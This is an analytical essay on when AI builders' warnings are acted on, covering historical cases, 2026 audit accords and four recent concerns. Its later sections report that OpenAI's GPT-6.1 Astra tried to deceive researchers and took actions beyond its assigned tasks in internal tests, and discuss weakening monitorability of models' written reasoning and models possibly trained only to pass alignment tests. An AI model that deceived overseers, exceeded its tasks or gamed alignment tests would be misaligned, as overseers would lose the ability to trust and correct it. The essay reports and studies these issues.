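A government task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, the task force and the companies set the first deadlines. Each company must have an internal safety team and an external auditor by 31 December, and standards for controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Companies face no penalties for missing the deadlines (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec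 31*).

The accord partly meets Amodei's first request. An auditor hired by a company may see much less than an evaluator who works in its offices every day, and how much the auditor sees depends on contracts that the companies have not yet published. Amodei's essay may well have contributed to the accord, which followed 17 days later and includes a similar idea. But Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures, and Coxon's resignation had already set off an outcry in Congress a few weeks before the midterm elections. The July statement is further from the accord, because its signatories had asked for tools to control the pace and the accord has none.

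### The November proposals

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei moved from proposing voluntary steps to proposing a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and measures to pace frontier AI development as a whole. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that under this law a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and the government could block dangerous training or releases. Amodei still thought stopping AI altogether was neither possible nor desirable.

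Anthropic adopted its own, shorter wait of 14 days and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. At about the same time, OpenAI's leaders argued that laboratories should prove their safety measures work before building more capable systems.

Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, had reported in October, before the essay appeared, that lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with the industry's leaders. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and Sacks again called them regulatory capture. Congress has not passed such a law. The deadlines of 3 December came three days after the essay, but they were not a response to it because they carried out the September accord.

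### Whom the warnings serve

It is reasonable to suspect that executives warn about AI to help their companies. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown benefits the company in the lead, and Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of calling for a slowdown in order to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Musk, the first rival to support Amodei, was renting data centres to Anthropic.

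Rules that a large company can easily afford can also ruin a small one. If an audit costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion pays 0.04 per cent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million pays a fifth. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on news of the November essay. One morning's trading proves little, but the rise suggests that investors did not expect the essay's plan to cost them dearly.

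AI companies have sometimes been more willing to support the idea of regulation than specific bills. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models, and the next year OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047.

The evidence against the suspicion that these warnings are self-interested is also strong. Hinton left Google before speaking freely, and Bengio is a professor and was not running an AI company. Russell was making the argument before Anthropic existed, and so was Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. A self-interested company may repeat a warning because it is useful, but these people's belief in it did not depend on Anthropic's profits.

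The details of the November plan are also some evidence that it was not an attempt to capture the regulators. Large companies usually want one national law that overrides stricter state laws and protects them from lawsuits, and a plan to capture the regulators would probably have included both. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company should still be liable for harm even if it had obeyed the new rules. The rules would also apply to frontier companies, so most start-ups would never have to pay for that audit.

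Anthropic's share prospectus, which warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", is poor evidence for either side. Companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks, and their lawyers would rather disclose too many than too few.

Mowshowitz, a writer who is very worried about AI, does not think Amodei is pretending, but he thinks Anthropic speeds up the AI race by leading it and that its example of good behaviour is still far from good enough to make up for that. Karpf is also willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to letting the industry police itself.

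In September, Sacks had proposed judging the companies' sincerity by whether they would slow down without the government. Anthropic has now slowed down slightly. Its 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter of what it wants the law to require, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it would have needed those six weeks before training anyway.

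## Which framings were taken up, and how incentives explain it

Anthropic's 14-day wait was a small concession, but builders have rarely won even that much. The table compares the nine cases. Google has two rows because its managers responded differently to the two warnings.

| Case | Framing | Request | Position of the warner | Who would have paid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1947–64 | Moral limit, lost jobs, loss of control | Think before sharing weapons research; let a union make or suppress automatic machinery; stop assuming faster is better | Tenured mathematician outside the AI field | Armed forces, manufacturers | Dismissed; absorbed into alignment research 50 years later |
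| Good, 1965–70 | Threat to survival, mixed with hope | Found an association to deal with the dangers | Statistician outside the AI field | Almost nobody | Request ignored; argument dismissed in 2009 |
| Weizenbaum, 1976 | Moral limit | Refuse certain tasks | Tenured computer scientist | Colby, speech researchers | Dismissed; partly absorbed as research questions |
| McDermott and Schank, 1984 | Overselling of a weak technology | More discipline, public education | Established professors | Any researcher who promised less | Dismissed by two fellow panellists |
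| CPSR and Parnas, 1984–87 | Technical fault | Stop pretending that missile defence could work | Researchers, and an adviser who resigned | Contractors, laboratories | Conclusion dismissed; advice about software absorbed |
| Russell, 2014–16 | Technical fault that could threaten survival | Fund safety research; change the field's goal | Co-author of the standard textbook | Few people for the research, everyone for the new goal | Research request heeded; new goal absorbed |
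| Google and Maven, 2018 | Moral limit | End one contract, adopt a policy | About 4,000 employees | Google's cloud business | Mostly heeded; the policy lasted until 2025 |
| Google and language models, 2020–21 | Technical faults, social harm | Weigh the costs before building bigger models | Two research leaders and outside academics | Companies building the models | Dismissed; vocabulary absorbed |
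| OpenAI's departing staff, 2020–24 | Neglect of safety, silenced staff | More effort on safety, freedom to speak | Employees, some with equity at stake | OpenAI | Safety warning absorbed; request about exit terms heeded |
| Public statements, 2023–26 | Threat to survival | From a six-month pause to tools for pacing | Prizewinners, executives, employees | Frontier companies and their investors | No general pause or ban; language absorbed |

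Five explanations could account for the last column. Researchers may take up the warnings that they can treat as technical problems. They may also be more likely to accept requests that let the work continue. The response may also depend on money, on the warner's standing and tone, or on pressure from outside the field. Nine cases are too few to prove any of these explanations, but they do show where each one fails.

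### From a fear to an experiment

According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* "operationalized" philosophers' concerns about human extinction. This gave researchers problems they could study by experiment, which they could not do with extinction itself. For example, a graduate student can simulate a cleaning robot and see whether it switches off its cameras.

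Requests for restraint tend to disappear in this conversion, as Weizenbaum's did when Buchanan turned his book into questions about how programs can explain themselves. Critics cited in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also argue that the safety field's focus on technology sidelined AI's more complicated effects on society.

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn's *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) describes how scientists publicly distinguish science from other activities by crediting it with selected qualities that the others lack. They do this "boundary work" to claim authority over new subjects, to exclude rivals as amateurs or pseudo-scientists, and to protect their independence by blaming outsiders for the consequences of research.

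One of Gieryn's examples is phrenology, the claim that people's characters can be read from the shape of their skulls. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists kept its champion, George Combe, out of scientific institutions, but scientists still adopted some of phrenology's ideas.

AI researchers treated the intelligence explosion in much the same way. The AAAI panel of 2008–09 included none of the idea's best-known advocates. By 2016 mainstream researchers were studying one of those advocates' main worries, badly stated goals, but set extinction aside as too speculative. Eden reports a cruder dismissal from outside the field, by an American think tank that called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites".

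Gieryn did not accuse the scientists he studied of bad faith, since science did have the qualities they claimed for it. Amodei and colleagues, too, were probably right that they would learn more from experiments than from imagining catastrophes.

But the Maven employees won with a purely moral objection, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues lost despite citing figures for carbon emissions and translation scores. Technical criticism can also do more than give researchers a new topic. In the late 1980s CPSR opposed an upgrade to the FBI's national crime database, arguing that it threatened privacy and was unreliable enough to produce false matches. Finn and DuPont write that the FBI dropped the plan because of this analysis. Their source is CPSR's president at the time, who had reason to give the group credit.

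### Stopping one project or all of them

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the call for a six-month pause, but ten weeks later they signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Their view of the danger can hardly have changed much in that time, so they probably decided based on what each statement required of them.

Yet some requests to stop succeed. In April 2018, the month of the Maven letter, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university. They feared that one of its centres, which was collaborating with an arms company, would develop autonomous weapons. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that KAIST soon said it would do no such work. KAIST may never have intended to, in which case the promise did not change its plans.

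The KAIST boycott and the Maven letter each concerned one piece of work at one institution, which could drop that work and continue everything else. When Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine became public later in 2018, two employees wrote anonymously that opposing one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

Even an easy request that nobody opposes can fail if nobody wants to fund it. Good's association would have required little of its members, but nobody seems to have founded it. Russell and his colleagues also asked for something that threatened nobody, and they found funders.

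### How money influences honest people

Google gave up a contract it could spare but kept building the language models it needed. OpenAI dropped its terms for departing employees within a week but did not give the superalignment team the computing power the team said it needed. These decisions are the best evidence that employers' interests determine what happens to a warning.

Companies also influence which warnings researchers write. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen without fraud. A company can keep its unwelcome findings private, or it can practice "industrial selection" by funding outside researchers who already hold convenient views, without interfering in their work.

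In an invented example, 20 researchers study the effects of chatbots. Ten emphasise the harm and ten the benefits, and each publishes two papers a year. A company then gives grants to the ten who emphasise the benefits, which lets each publish four a year. All 20 researchers write honestly, but the share of papers that emphasise benefits has risen from half to two-thirds.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues take most of their evidence from the social media industry and older ones such as tobacco. Their main example from AI is Timnit Gebru, and they leave out Google's account of her departure.

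In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked for industry funding among computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They could trace the research funding of 33 who had published on AI ethics, and 19 of these (58 per cent) had received grants or awards directly from large technology companies. Including student funding and past jobs raised the total to 32. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had an organiser with current or recent ties to these companies. The exception, a workshop on finance, featured four heads of AI from big banks.

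These figures show that company funding was widespread, but not that companies singled out their critics. Among all the AI professors whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could trace, 48 out of 83 (also 58 per cent) had received direct funding. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies intended to influence anyone, and they admit choosing their comparison with the tobacco industry partly because it provokes a gut reaction, which is a poor reason to accept the comparison.

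Companies also play a large part in producing the evidence about their own products. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed five years of studies of how companies try to build AI responsibly, and found both progress and persistent problems. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research. Their conclusion could still be right, but it would be more convincing if people who don't work for such companies reached it too.

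*A genealogy of AI safety* has some evidence against the idea that research simply follows money. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, received about $1 million in the grants the paper counts, and attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. But grants don't include what companies pay their own interpretability researchers, so the gap may be much smaller than it looks.

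### When people get used to a risk

People can act on an employer's interests without consciously choosing money over safety. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a case of managers breaking rules, but found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making procedure. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. They kept making repairs and the shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk.

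Before the last launch, engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C) but did not have enough data to convince the managers. The shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C), and all seven people on board died. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process in which people gradually accept a departure from safety standards as normal because nothing has gone badly wrong yet.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies face the same danger. Every release that causes no catastrophe makes the next one easier to approve, and employees who want to delay it have to prove that it is unsafe. This would explain how sincere people at a company can hear a colleague's warning, follow every safety procedure and carry on.

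Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the same evidence also fits companies that are learning. A company might relax a safety rule because staff have got used to a risk, or because tests have shown that the rule was unnecessary. They suggest using timing to distinguish the two. Companies that are learning should change their policies after new safety findings, and companies that are drifting should change them after moves by competitors.

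They have not yet carried out this test. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that the largest AI companies had weakened important safety commitments while their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The report suggests drift, but the institute campaigns against superintelligence, and a list of weakened commitments does not show why the companies weakened them.

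### Leaving and speaking up

An explanation based on interests can be stretched to fit any decision. Google's managers wanted the Maven contract and defended it before they gave it up. If we explain the reversal by saying that Google's real interest was in keeping its engineers, "interest" risks meaning whatever the company ended up doing.

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Belfield argues that AI employees had a strong voice in 2018 because they could easily leave and were hard to replace. New specialists could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers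 generally.

If this account is right, employees should lose power when the supply of specialists grows faster than demand, as Belfield wrote in 2020. The 2026 petition at Google failed after a period of layoffs, which fits this prediction, though the failure probably had other causes too.

Leaving without speaking out, as Dario Amodei's group did at OpenAI in 2020, achieved little inside the companies. That is one reason Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement mattered.

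### Famous names and bad manners

Weizenbaum's reviewers wrote at length about his tone, and Russell's textbook made it hard to call Russell ignorant of AI. Standing and politeness clearly help a builder get a hearing, but they seem to have much less effect on what people do afterward.

Yoshua Bengio's record is a useful check because he signed three requests. The 2015 request for research succeeded, but the later ones for a pause and a ban failed, even though he had won the Turing Award by then. The later requests also asked AI developers to give up far more. The Google employees who protested Project Maven won despite their blunt tone.

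People who worried about extinction also gained influence without waiting for the field's approval. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), describe them as an "epistemic community", a network of people who share ideas about what is true and how to find out. This community spread its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Its members now work across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, according to a summary of the research from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre.

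Good had no such community in 1970, which may partly explain why so few people took up his argument until others revived it. But members of a close community can also make the same mistake together. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes that members publish enough for outsiders to check their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by working outside universities, these researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks.

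### Pressure from outside

Only an outside authority can bind every competitor at once. California enacted some of the demands in the 2024 letter from AI employees, and the White House got six companies to accept deadlines for hiring auditors. In both cases, officials chose which parts of the warnings to act on.

It is also hard to separate the effect of a warning from that of an accident. The break-in at Hugging Face gave politicians a reason to act that no open letter had given them.

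Outside authority isn't always necessary, since no law made Google leave Maven or OpenAI drop its exit terms. Governments can hold a company to its decision, but they have their own interests and don't always favour caution, as Anthropic found when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

### Early, vague or wrong

Many of these failures have a simpler explanation. Some warnings came before anyone could act on them, some were too vague to act on, and some were wrong. The cases fall roughly into these groups as follows.

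- **Early:** Wiener and Good on loss of control.
- **Vague:** Weizenbaum on "obscene" research, McDermott on discipline, the one-sentence statement of 2023, and the proposed ban on superintelligence.
- **Wrong in an important part:** Wiener on mass unemployment within 20 years, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues on the effort that larger language models would waste.
- **Clear and timely:** Parnas on missile defence software, Russell and his colleagues on research, the Maven employees, Bender, Gebru and colleagues on cost and documentation, and OpenAI's departing staff on exit terms and computing power.

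The March 2023 letter is harder to classify. It specifically asked for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but Amodei thinks it came too early for anyone to use the pause well. The 2026 pacing statement was timely but vague about the tools it called for.

None of the early, vague or wrong warnings led anyone to halt a project. These faults are enough to explain most of the failures to act on warnings before 1980. There is no need to suppose that colleagues were protecting their grants when they turned down a request they could not have carried out. McCarthy's reply that little could be done about a superhuman machine in 1973 was reasonable.

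Still, being early is a weaker excuse than the other two. Barkett and colleagues cite David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control before people understand its effects, which they don't until it is in wide use. If Collingridge was right, a warning that comes early enough to be easy to follow will usually look speculative.

Clarity alone does not explain why some clear warnings were acted on and others were not. Google gave way on one contract, OpenAI gave way on a set of exit terms, and funders paid for Russell's research. But the government kept funding missile defence, Google kept building larger models, and OpenAI did not shift its priorities as far as Jan Leike wanted. Those last three requests would have required far larger sacrifices. Clarity seems to have been necessary before anyone would stop anything, and among the clear requests, those requiring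 the smallest sacrifices did best.

That conclusion rests on about half a dozen examples and on hindsight. The engineers Vaughan studied lacked the data to prove their case the night before the launch, so their managers could have called the warning vague.

### The pause that biologists took

Another field did stop at its own researchers' request. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

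About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could restart under precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines the next year.

The technique was new and few laboratories could use it, which helped because the signatories could reach many of the people concerned. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in March 2023 only a handful of companies could train a model more powerful than GPT-4, and none of them announced a pause.

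Public funding was probably more important. The NIH paid for much of the American work and could refuse grants to anyone who ignored its rules. No company yet had a product that depended on recombinant DNA, and Genentech, the first well-known firm, was not founded until 1976. A biologist who delayed an experiment might lose a discovery to a rival, but had no investors to answer to.

The request was also specific enough that biologists could tell whether a planned experiment was on the list, and most of the work was paused for only seven months. They knew how to use the time because they already had methods for containing dangerous microbes. The 2023 letter set a time limit too, but there was no agreed way to measure whether an untrained model would be more powerful than GPT-4.

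Several of Berg's co-signatories worked on recombinant DNA themselves, so nobody could accuse them of trying to hold back competitors while they carried on. The organisers at Asilomar also kept the subject narrow by leaving biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which Gieryn would probably call boundary work. Weizenbaum had wanted scientists to consider stopping such research on moral grounds, but the biologists stopped because of a physical hazard they thought they could contain.

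The hazard turned out to be much smaller than they had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules before the end of the decade.

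## Whether the pattern predicts which present concerns will be acted on

Google let the Maven contract expire, OpenAI dropped its exit terms, and funders paid for the research that Russell and his colleagues wanted. These cases suggest that people act on a builder's warning when, and only when, a specific remedy exists, a body with power adopts it, and the work can continue.

The rule comes from the past cases, so fitting most of them is no evidence for it. It has to be able to fail on new ones. This is difficult because the rule requires a body with power to adopt the remedy, and a government or company that does so has nearly heeded the warning already. But it may still not carry the remedy out. For example, six companies agreed to outside auditing at the White House in September 2026, which doesn't guarantee that the audits will happen. The rule would be wrong if powerful bodies often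 adopted remedies and then did nothing, or if companies abandoned whole lines of work because their builders asked them to.

Four concerns from the second half of 2026 can serve as new cases. Much of the evidence for two of them comes from outside evaluators, who are not strictly builders.

### Flaws in the internet's cryptography

Cryptography protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that should be too hard for an attacker to solve. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that each company had been testing unreleased models when its researchers discovered, independently of the other company, that part of the internet's cryptography is weaker than people had believed. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them.

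Anthropic and OpenAI had already told the US government about the encryption flaws their models found. On 2 December three federal bodies said publicly that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day one of them, the National Security Agency, issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Despite the difference in tone, the government advised switching faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind that is designed to withstand quantum computers and does not share the weaknesses because it relies on different mathematics.

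This concern meets every condition. The replacement already existed, by luck, because standards bodies had spent years preparing for quantum computers rather than AI. AI companies could continue their work, and most of the cost will fall on the organisations that must update their systems. Federal agencies backed the remedy. The rule therefore predicts that people will heed the warning, and so far they have. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

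This is a provisional hit, because the two companies have set a new deadline but have not finished switching. It will become a miss if they fail to meet that date or if few other organisations follow. The companies have not said that the kind of mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures is affected, but if it is, Bitcoin could be a harder test, because nobody has the authority to order its users to change.

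### A model that OpenAI kept back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human help. But in internal tests it tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

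To address its testers' concerns, OpenAI only had to withhold this version. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it had a recent model to sell, and it could keep developing the next one. It could also make the decision alone. The rule predicts that OpenAI would heed its testers, and OpenAI did. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the delay was short.

OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want a program that exceeds its instructions, and the break-in at Hugging Face that summer had shown how badly such behaviour could turn out. OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed earlier safety warnings, which may count against the rule, but too little is public to say whether those warnings came with a specific remedy.

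Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with taking its duty seriously but objects that a private company should not make such a decision alone. That objection also exposes a weakness in the rule. When the company itself is the body with power, the rule gives very little basis for predicting what will happen until the company has decided.

### Reasoning that overseers can read

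Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language as they work. Developers typically have another model read this text and a record of the first model's actions, so they can stop the first model before it causes harm. Researchers have warned that the written reasoning may stop being a reliable guide to what a model is doing.

Some of the most recent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation that tests models before their release. In May 2026 it warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless people intervened effectively. It then tracked the properties that make it possible to monitor models. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

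Nobody has a settled remedy. In October UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers, but wanted to help the industry work out good practice, which might later inform formal standards. The rule therefore predicts that developers will study the problem but will not hold models back because of it.

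The prediction roughly matched the situation in December 2026, but seven months after the May report is too early to judge it. It will be wrong if, before there is an agreed remedy, a leading company withholds a model because overseers can no longer learn enough from its reasoning.

### A risk report that left room for doubt

In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

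The reviewers also described their review as "relatively lightweight", since they worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

It is hard to say what Anthropic could do to satisfy them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

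Without a better method, a cautious company could stop until somebody found one. Anthropic has moved away from that option. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the AI companies, that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

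The rule predicts that Anthropic will keep developing models without first proving that they are not misaligned. It is also too early to tell whether this prediction is right, because Anthropic has had only a few weeks to respond.

Anthropic gave METR much better access, but not in response to the published review. Five days before the review was published, Anthropic had announced that a METR team would get access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) linked this to Amodei's September commitment and the White House accord.

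The new access let METR see much more than before, but its readers still had to take a good deal on trust. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because the company wanted to avoid helping other developers.

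| Concern | Specific remedy | Could the work continue? | Body with power behind it | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in cryptography | Switch to newer standards | Yes | US agencies | Heeded | Hit, provisionally |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Withhold the model | Yes | OpenAI | Heeded | Hit |
| Written reasoning | None settled | Unclear | None | Not heeded | Too early |
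| Doubts about Anthropic's risk report | None settled | Not if Anthropic waited for proof | None | Not heeded | Too early |

### How easily luck could produce this

Two hits and no misses is limited evidence for the rule. If people heeded half of all warnings at random, the rule would still have a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four concerns.

That may seem unlikely enough to be interesting. But at least five explanations were available for the past cases, and each could have produced a rule. If the five rules were independent, the chance that at least one would match all four outcomes by luck is:

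1 − (15/16)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.28

Someone who tried all five rules and published only the best would therefore have a perfect score to report about 28 per cent of the time, even if none of the rules had any predictive value. With only two known outcomes, a rule matches both by luck 1 time in 4, and at least one of five rules does so about 76 per cent of the time. It would take nine correct predictions in a row to bring that figure below 1 per cent.

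Comparing the predictions with coin tosses also makes failure look harder to predict than it is. Most requests for restraint in the past cases failed. If people ignore or reject four warnings in five, somebody who knows nothing about four unrelated warnings and always predicts failure has a 41 per cent chance of being right about all four. The two predictions of "not heeded" would therefore be weak evidence even if they came true.

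The four concerns are also related. Anthropic or OpenAI is directly involved in at least three of them, and all four were current within about five months of the Hugging Face break-in. If that incident made companies and officials more willing to act on any warning, the two correct predictions may count as only one, and a single prediction would be right by chance half the time.

Other rules also fit. In their book *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House security official, and R.P. Eddy studied experts whose predictions of disaster went unheeded. According to MIT News, Clarke said people often discount a possible catastrophe because it has never happened before, which he called "first occurrence syndrome". This suggests a rule that people heed a warning once somebody has shown them the problem.

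A rule based on demonstrations makes the same four predictions. The companies had found flaws in cryptography, and GPT-6.1 Astra had tried to deceive real researchers. Nobody could point to a disaster that occurred because a model's reasoning had become uninformative or because Anthropic's risk report had missed something. The four concerns therefore cannot show whether remedies or demonstrations matter more.

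Clarke also said that decision makers ask which other experts agree. Two companies had found the cryptographic weaknesses separately, so his explanation fits that case too.

Clarke and Eddy's scheme has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Clarke told Big Think that they sorted the reasons warnings fail into four groups: the person giving the warning, the decision makers, the issue itself and the critics. According to IBM, these groups cover 24 factors. If each factor were a yes-or-no question, there would be more than 16 million possible combinations. The disasters in one book are too few to show which factors matter, though they can suggest which ones to study.

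### Forgotten warnings and false alarms

Warnings that came true are also more likely to survive in the historical record. Suppose engineers issue 100 warnings and 20 are right. Historians remember 15 of the right ones, because disasters followed, and only 5 of the wrong ones. Anyone who studied the surviving record would conclude that engineers are right three-quarters of the time, when the true figure is one-fifth.

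The forgotten warnings could also change the rule's score. Some probably came with a specific remedy that a company quietly adopted, and nobody wrote about it because nothing went wrong. Others may have met every condition without being acted on.

The EU's European Environment Agency faced this problem with *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, its two reports on hazards such as lead in petrol, mercury and the pesticide DDT. Most of the cases are "false negatives", in which there were early warnings but nobody took preventive action. The agency acknowledged that its first report, in 2001, left a gap by not analysing "false positives", in which governments regulated as a precaution and later found that they had not needed to. The second report covers these in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner.

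False alarms are hard to count. In 2007, Hansen and other researchers examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as genuine. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, thought their question was excellent but their method was poor. He objected that they had used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as "real".

The share of false alarms can depend heavily on how researchers count uncertain risks. Suppose 40 of the 88 risks were still uncertain. False alarms would make up about 5 per cent of the cases if researchers counted those 40 as real, but 50 per cent if they counted them as false alarms.

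AI has many risks of this kind. Nobody yet knows whether Good's warning about an intelligence explosion was a false alarm, so a study that labeled it today would mostly record the researchers' own opinion. The rule partly avoids this problem because it predicts only whether people will act on a warning, not whether they are right to. The warning behind the biologists' 1974 pause therefore counts as heeded, whatever the size of the hazard.

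### How knowing the outcome affects the coding

To test the rule, someone has to decide whether each case meets its conditions, which researchers call coding. A coder who already knows what happened can easily judge cases unfairly without noticing.

The condition that "the work can continue" can be read broadly or narrowly. Google's work as a whole could continue after Maven, but its work on Maven had to end. Missile defence seems to fail the condition, because Parnas's argument left no reason to build the system, yet most of what the contractors and laboratories did could have continued. A coder who knows that Google gave way and the government did not may choose the broad meaning for Google and the narrow one for missile defence, which would make the rule appear to explain a difference that the coder introduced.

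The METR case can also be read in two ways. If METR's complaint is that evaluators lacked access, Anthropic was already providing the remedy by granting it. If the complaint is that nobody can yet show a model to be safe, Anthropic has no remedy to adopt.

In an example outside the four, Cotra writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down a stage of their models' training to improve safety after a series of incidents. A critic could count this as a miss for the rule because the companies held back part of the work, while a supporter could count it as a hit because they carried on with everything else.

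In a critical review of Clarke and Eddy's book, Bayesian Investor (2018) raised a similar question about how they picked their cases. The reviewer judged them better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate, but was not convinced that they had explained how they did it. Without such an explanation, readers cannot apply the method to new warnings.

### What a fair test would need

A better study would separate the people who read the warnings from the people who judge the outcomes. It could work like this:

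1. Researchers choose a period and a set of places to search, such as open letters, resignation statements and safety papers. They record every warning they find there, including those that nobody answered.
2. Two coders read only documents from before anyone responded. Working separately, they record what the warning asked for, what "the work" was, and whether a remedy and a willing body with power existed.
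3. Two other coders read only later documents and record what people had done after a fixed time, perhaps two years.
4. The researchers compare the rule with its rivals, and with the simple guess that nobody will do anything. They treat warnings about the same incident as one case.

If the paired coders often disagree, the definitions are too loose. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would also need roughly 50 unrelated warnings to distinguish a rule that is right 70 per cent of the time from a coin toss.

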